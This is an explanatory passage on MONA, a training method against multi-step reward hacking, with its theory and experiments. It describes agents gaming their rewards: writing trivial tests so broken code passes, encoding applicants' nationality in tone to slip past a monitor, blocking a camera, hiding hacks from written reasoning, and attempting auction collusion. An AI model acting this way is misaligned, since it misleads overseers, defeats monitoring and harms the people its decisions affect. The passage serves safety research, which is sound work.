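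The method targets multi-step reward hacking. An agent hacks its reward when it scores highly in a way its designer would not want. The hack is multi-step if it depends on at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone, as when an agent covers a sensor and then does something the sensor would have caught.

### How MONA scores an action

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the rewards that follow it. Under MONA, it gets credit only for the reward at that step and for an overseer's approval:

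```
ordinary:  r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …
MONA:      r(t) + approval(t)
```

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a model trained on people's ratings, another language model or a handwritten rule, but it must not use observations of the action's consequences.

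Engineers let the agent work through the whole task, split the record into single steps, and add the approval to each step's reward. They then run a standard learning algorithm as if every step were a complete task.

The earlier example of local news and a partisan article can show what this removes. A moderate reader gives local news 3 clicks and the partisan article 1, while a hardened reader gives them 1 and 6. Suppose that the partisan article hardens opinions overnight, and that the site trains its recommender on two days of clicks:

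| Articles shown | Day 1 | Day 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local news twice | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Partisan article twice | 1 | 6 | 7 |

Ordinary training favours the partisan article. Under MONA, the recommender shows local news, which gets 3 clicks on the first day while the partisan article gets 1, unless an editor's approval favours the partisan article by more than 2. But if the partisan article hardens opinions within minutes, before the reader decides what to click on, the extra clicks arrive in the same step. The partisan article then gets 6 clicks against 3 for local news, and only the editor's disapproval can prevent the manipulation. MONA also doesn't protect a reader who arrives with hardened opinions, since the partisan article gets that reader's clicks at once.

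The recommender also loses credit for harmless long-term benefits. If an article introduces a reader to a columnist they will follow for years, the recommender gets credit only if the editor foresees it.

### Which incentives disappear

In the causal influence diagrams for the two methods, s₁ is the immediate result of the action a₁, and the bottom row contains the rewards that count towards the choice of a₁:

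```
Ordinary training        MONA
a₁ → s₁ → s₂ → s₃        a₁ → s₁ → s₂ → s₃
     ↓    ↓    ↓              ↓
     r₁   r₂   r₃             r₁ and approval
```

Theorem 3.1 of the paper shows that an agent under ordinary training has instrumental control incentives on every later state and reward, while an agent under MONA has them only on the immediate result, the immediate reward and the approval.

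The proof applies the graphical test of Everitt and colleagues, which looks for a directed path from the decision through a variable to a utility node. In the left-hand diagram, the path a₁ → s₁ → s₂ → s₃ → r₃ passes through every later state. In the right-hand diagram, s₂ and s₃ still respond to the action, but no arrow leads from either of them to a utility node. The test shows only that the remaining incentives are possible, although the theorem is worded as if the agent always had them.

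An agent trained this way has no incentive to win an overseer's trust now so that its later actions are approved more easily, because later approval does not count towards the reward for the current action. It can still gain reward by making the current action look better than it is.

MONA and a path-specific objective both remove incentives without measuring the effects involved, but they cut different paths:

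| | Path-specific objective | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden paths | Those through a named delicate state | Those through anything after the current step |
| What the designer supplies | A default action, a value for the delicate state and a model of the reward | An overseer's judgement of each action |
| Permitted long-term effects | Count in full | Count as far as the overseer foresees them |
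| Influence on the delicate state within a step | Earns no credit | Can earn credit |

MONA therefore suits a designer who can't list everything the agent might tamper with. Farquhar and colleagues regard Everitt and colleagues' recommender, which gets its reward from predicted clicks, as a special case of MONA with no reward from the environment.

In theory, good approval can eliminate MONA's loss in performance. If the approval equals the future reward that an optimal policy would collect, the MONA agent's policy is optimal. If it equals the future reward that some expert would collect, the agent does at least as well as the expert. But performance here means the reward collected, even if that reward is faulty. If the best way to collect it is to block a camera, the optimal policy blocks the camera, and approval based on that policy will favour doing so. MONA is safer only if the overseer's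 approval differs from a perfect forecast of the faulty reward.

### Tests that make bad code look good

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's score was the share of Gemini's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, with ten random seeds per method. Gemini already solved such problems well, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions.

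Both methods used the same rewards. Ordinary training passed the score for the code back to the step that wrote the tests, while MONA did not.

For the first 300 to 400 training steps, both agents made fewer and fewer obvious mistakes. After about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was cheating. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. This earned slightly more reward than a correct solution would have, because the penalty was 0.002 per character and `return A` is eight characters shorter than `return sorted(A)`. Later in training, the agent's code returned a constant. The MONA agent got a lower measured reward but did better on tests that neither agent had written.

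The test-writing reward alone does not explain the MONA agent's good behaviour. Ten copies of an easy, correct test score as well as ten varied tests, and probably better on average, since varied tests are easier to get wrong. Cutting the path removed the large gain from writing easy tests, but the habit of writing varied ones must have come mostly from the model's earlier training.

### Loan decisions and hidden nationality

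In another experiment, the same model assessed invented loan applications. It first summarised each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan after seeing only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention or hint of nationality.

The researchers built the data so that using nationality would increase the reward. They labelled an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses, reversed 30% of the labels at random, and then made every applicant labelled "accept" Welsh and every other applicant English. A correct decision earned 1 and an incorrect one −1. An agent that used only income and expenses could average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that also used nationality could average 1.

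Across five seeds per method, the MONA agent reached roughly 0.4 and the ordinary agent clearly exceeded it. The monitor caught neither, giving average penalties below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described one Welsh woman's loan as small compared with her income. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it added that the loan was still significant because she had so little money left over.

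To confirm that nationality caused the decisions, the researchers made the same change to nationality throughout the data and kept the original labels. The score of an agent that decided purely by nationality would fall from 1 to −1. The ordinary agent's score dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed. Since the deciding step never saw the application, any effect of nationality must have passed through the summary.

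Part of the ordinary agent's hack needed no coordination between its two steps. Early in training, when the researchers gave the agent's summaries to an untrained copy of the model, the copy decided almost as well as the agent did. The agent learned to read its own hints better than the untrained copy could only later in training.

The model was not hiding nationality in response to the monitor either. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty and so rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still left nationality out and encoded it in the tone. They suggest that the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training began.

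### A camera that the agent can block

The third experiment covers longer sequences of actions. An agent on a four-by-four grid earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designer wants one box in the hole, but an agent can use one box to block the camera and then push both into the hole.

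The researchers calculated the approval from how well an agent with the intended behaviour could do from each position. With this approval, the agent delivered one box when the horizon was one step, but learned to block the camera when the horizon was long enough, so approval alone did not prevent the hack.

They then added random noise to the approval to imitate a less competent overseer. The agent needed a longer horizon to finish the task, but even with a lot of noise there was a horizon at which it performed well without hacking. When the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, longer horizons were safe. A real designer would not know how many steps the shortest hack takes, and so would have to guess cautiously.

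The guarantee is also less strict when the horizon is several steps. Suppose an action gets credit for today's and tomorrow's rewards. The agent will choose tomorrow's action partly for the reward on the day after, so that later reward indirectly affects the value of today's action. A longer horizon also doesn't always increase the measured reward. In a problem built by Farquhar and colleagues, looking one step ahead earns 91 and looking two steps ahead earns −91.

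Heath has since extended the camera experiment. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the ideal overseer with classifiers that learned from examples to predict whether a move would lead to the intended behaviour or to the hack:

| Training method | Episodes with the hack | Episodes with the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
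| MONA, learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath took the first two rows from results the original team had released, so they are not an independent replication. The last row is weak evidence of safety because, as Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most configurations were run only once. Longer training might make the agent more competent or bring back the hack.

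### The price of a short horizon

In the coding experiment, the MONA agent got less measured reward but wrote better programs. In the loan experiment, it got a reward of about 0.4 when 1 was possible, but the designer did not want it to get the extra reward. Losing an excellent strategy because no overseer understands it would be less welcome. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, one of its moves looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had great difficulty producing that move.

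For this reason they advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose hacks people could still notice and correct, but they expect it to become useful when agents find hacks that overseers can't detect. A sceptic could reply that engineers who see a hack will shorten the horizon or correct the reward anyway, and those who see nothing wrong will be reluctant to accept a visible loss of performance. The case for MONA then depends on knowing in advance where undetected hacks are likely. The loan experiment gives one indication of where, since a monitor's near-perfect record there was compatible with decisions based on nationality.

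### How approval can reopen the path

The theorem assumes that the overseer judges an action without seeing its later consequences. A designer might drop this assumption to make the approval more accurate. Farquhar and colleagues did so in the loan task by giving each summary to a frozen copy of the model and using the reward for that copy's decision as the approval. The agent could not coordinate with its own later step, but it learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy. Nationality again affected the decisions, even though the agent was still optimising only one step.

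The frozen copy had become part of a new path, which ran from the summary through the copy's decision to the approval. Like decoupled approval, this setup uses something other than the agent's own future reward, but a frozen copy still responds to what the agent writes.

The paper ranks several ways of producing approval, starting with the safest:

- The overseer imagines finishing the task personally and asks whether the action would help.
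- The overseer estimates how useful the action will be if the agent carries on. The coding and loan experiments used approval of this kind.
- The overseer consults a better forecaster, such as a prediction market. Traders might notice nationality hidden in a summary and predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why.
- The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and scores the result. The agent can then gain by steering the overseer into completing a hack.
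- The agent finishes the task and the overseer scores the result. In the real environment, this amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

Outcomes can also get back into training through decisions that people don't think of as part of the reward. An overseer who sees how earlier episodes ended may start to approve of steps that preceded high scores, including the first steps of a hack. Engineers who train several MONA agents and keep the one with the highest total reward are selecting for long-term results, as population-based training did in the recommender simulation.

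Even with the safest kind of approval, the agent can still influence the overseer within a step. It can flatter a user, or write code that recognises the ten test inputs and returns the expected answers. If the agent explains its action before the overseer scores it, the overseer has more information, but the agent has more opportunity to mislead. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend steps small enough that an overseer can evaluate each one accurately and no single step can do unacceptable harm. This could severely restrict a very capable agent.

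### Training pressure on the written reasoning

A path to the reward can also run through a model's written reasoning. Many language models reason in writing before they answer, and engineers read this text to check whether a model is cheating. If a penalty for cheating depends on the text, a model can avoid it by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it.

Google measured the results of one small run, not part of any production model, in which training acted on this text. Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the model's solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes these figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Dragan and Popa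 (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, present Google's approach to the safety of that model.

Anyone who counted only the words would have concluded that the model was hacking much less. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as their typical features, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have increased from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80. This calculation is rough because the features are signs of hacking, not a count of it.

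In a comparable run where the training signal no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking about as often as before. This supports Google's explanation that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning it in the other run, but one small run and one comparison are too little evidence to estimate the size of the effect in other models.

Hiding the reasoning from the training signal cuts this path, but the reasoning can still be an incomplete record. In the loan experiment, the model did not mention nationality even when doing so would have earned a reward.

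### Incentives and learned behaviour

The theorem about MONA describes what would raise an agent's score. A trained model's behaviour also depends on what it tried during training and what it had learned before training.

An incentive does not always produce the behaviour it rewards. In an experiment that Farquhar and colleagues left out of their main results, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each was willing to pay more than the other in half of them, so both could have profited by taking turns to win at a very low price. The researchers expected agents to learn this under ordinary training but not under MONA. The ordinary agents tried to collude, for instance by opening with a bid of 0.0001 to signal a high limit or 0.01 to signal a low one, and they earned more when they did. But they always drifted back to competitive bidding, like the MONA agents. The researchers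 blame problems with the training setup.

Conversely, a behaviour can persist without an incentive. A model may have a goal or habit from earlier training, and if acting on it does not lower the reward at any single step, MONA does not train it away. Training on single steps can also produce long-term behaviour. Language models that learn only to predict the next word still write coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo's objection that a model trained myopically might still learn to optimise for something within a task. They also note that a model with a particular "character" might pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning does not encourage. An agent might also take the first step of a hack because that step looks good in itself, and then find that it can easily complete the rest.

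MONA can remove an existing habit if the habit lowers the overseer's approval. When the researchers started the camera task with an agent that always hacked, MONA training taught it the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an untrained agent needed. Each move towards the camera delayed delivery of the first box, which lowered the approval. Approval would not discourage a habit in the same way if the overseer neither noticed nor penalised it.

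To find out whether a trained model uses a forbidden path, engineers have to test the model itself. For example, they can change the nationality on a loan application and see whether the model's answer changes. This test would reveal the path whether the model learned it from the reward or from earlier training.
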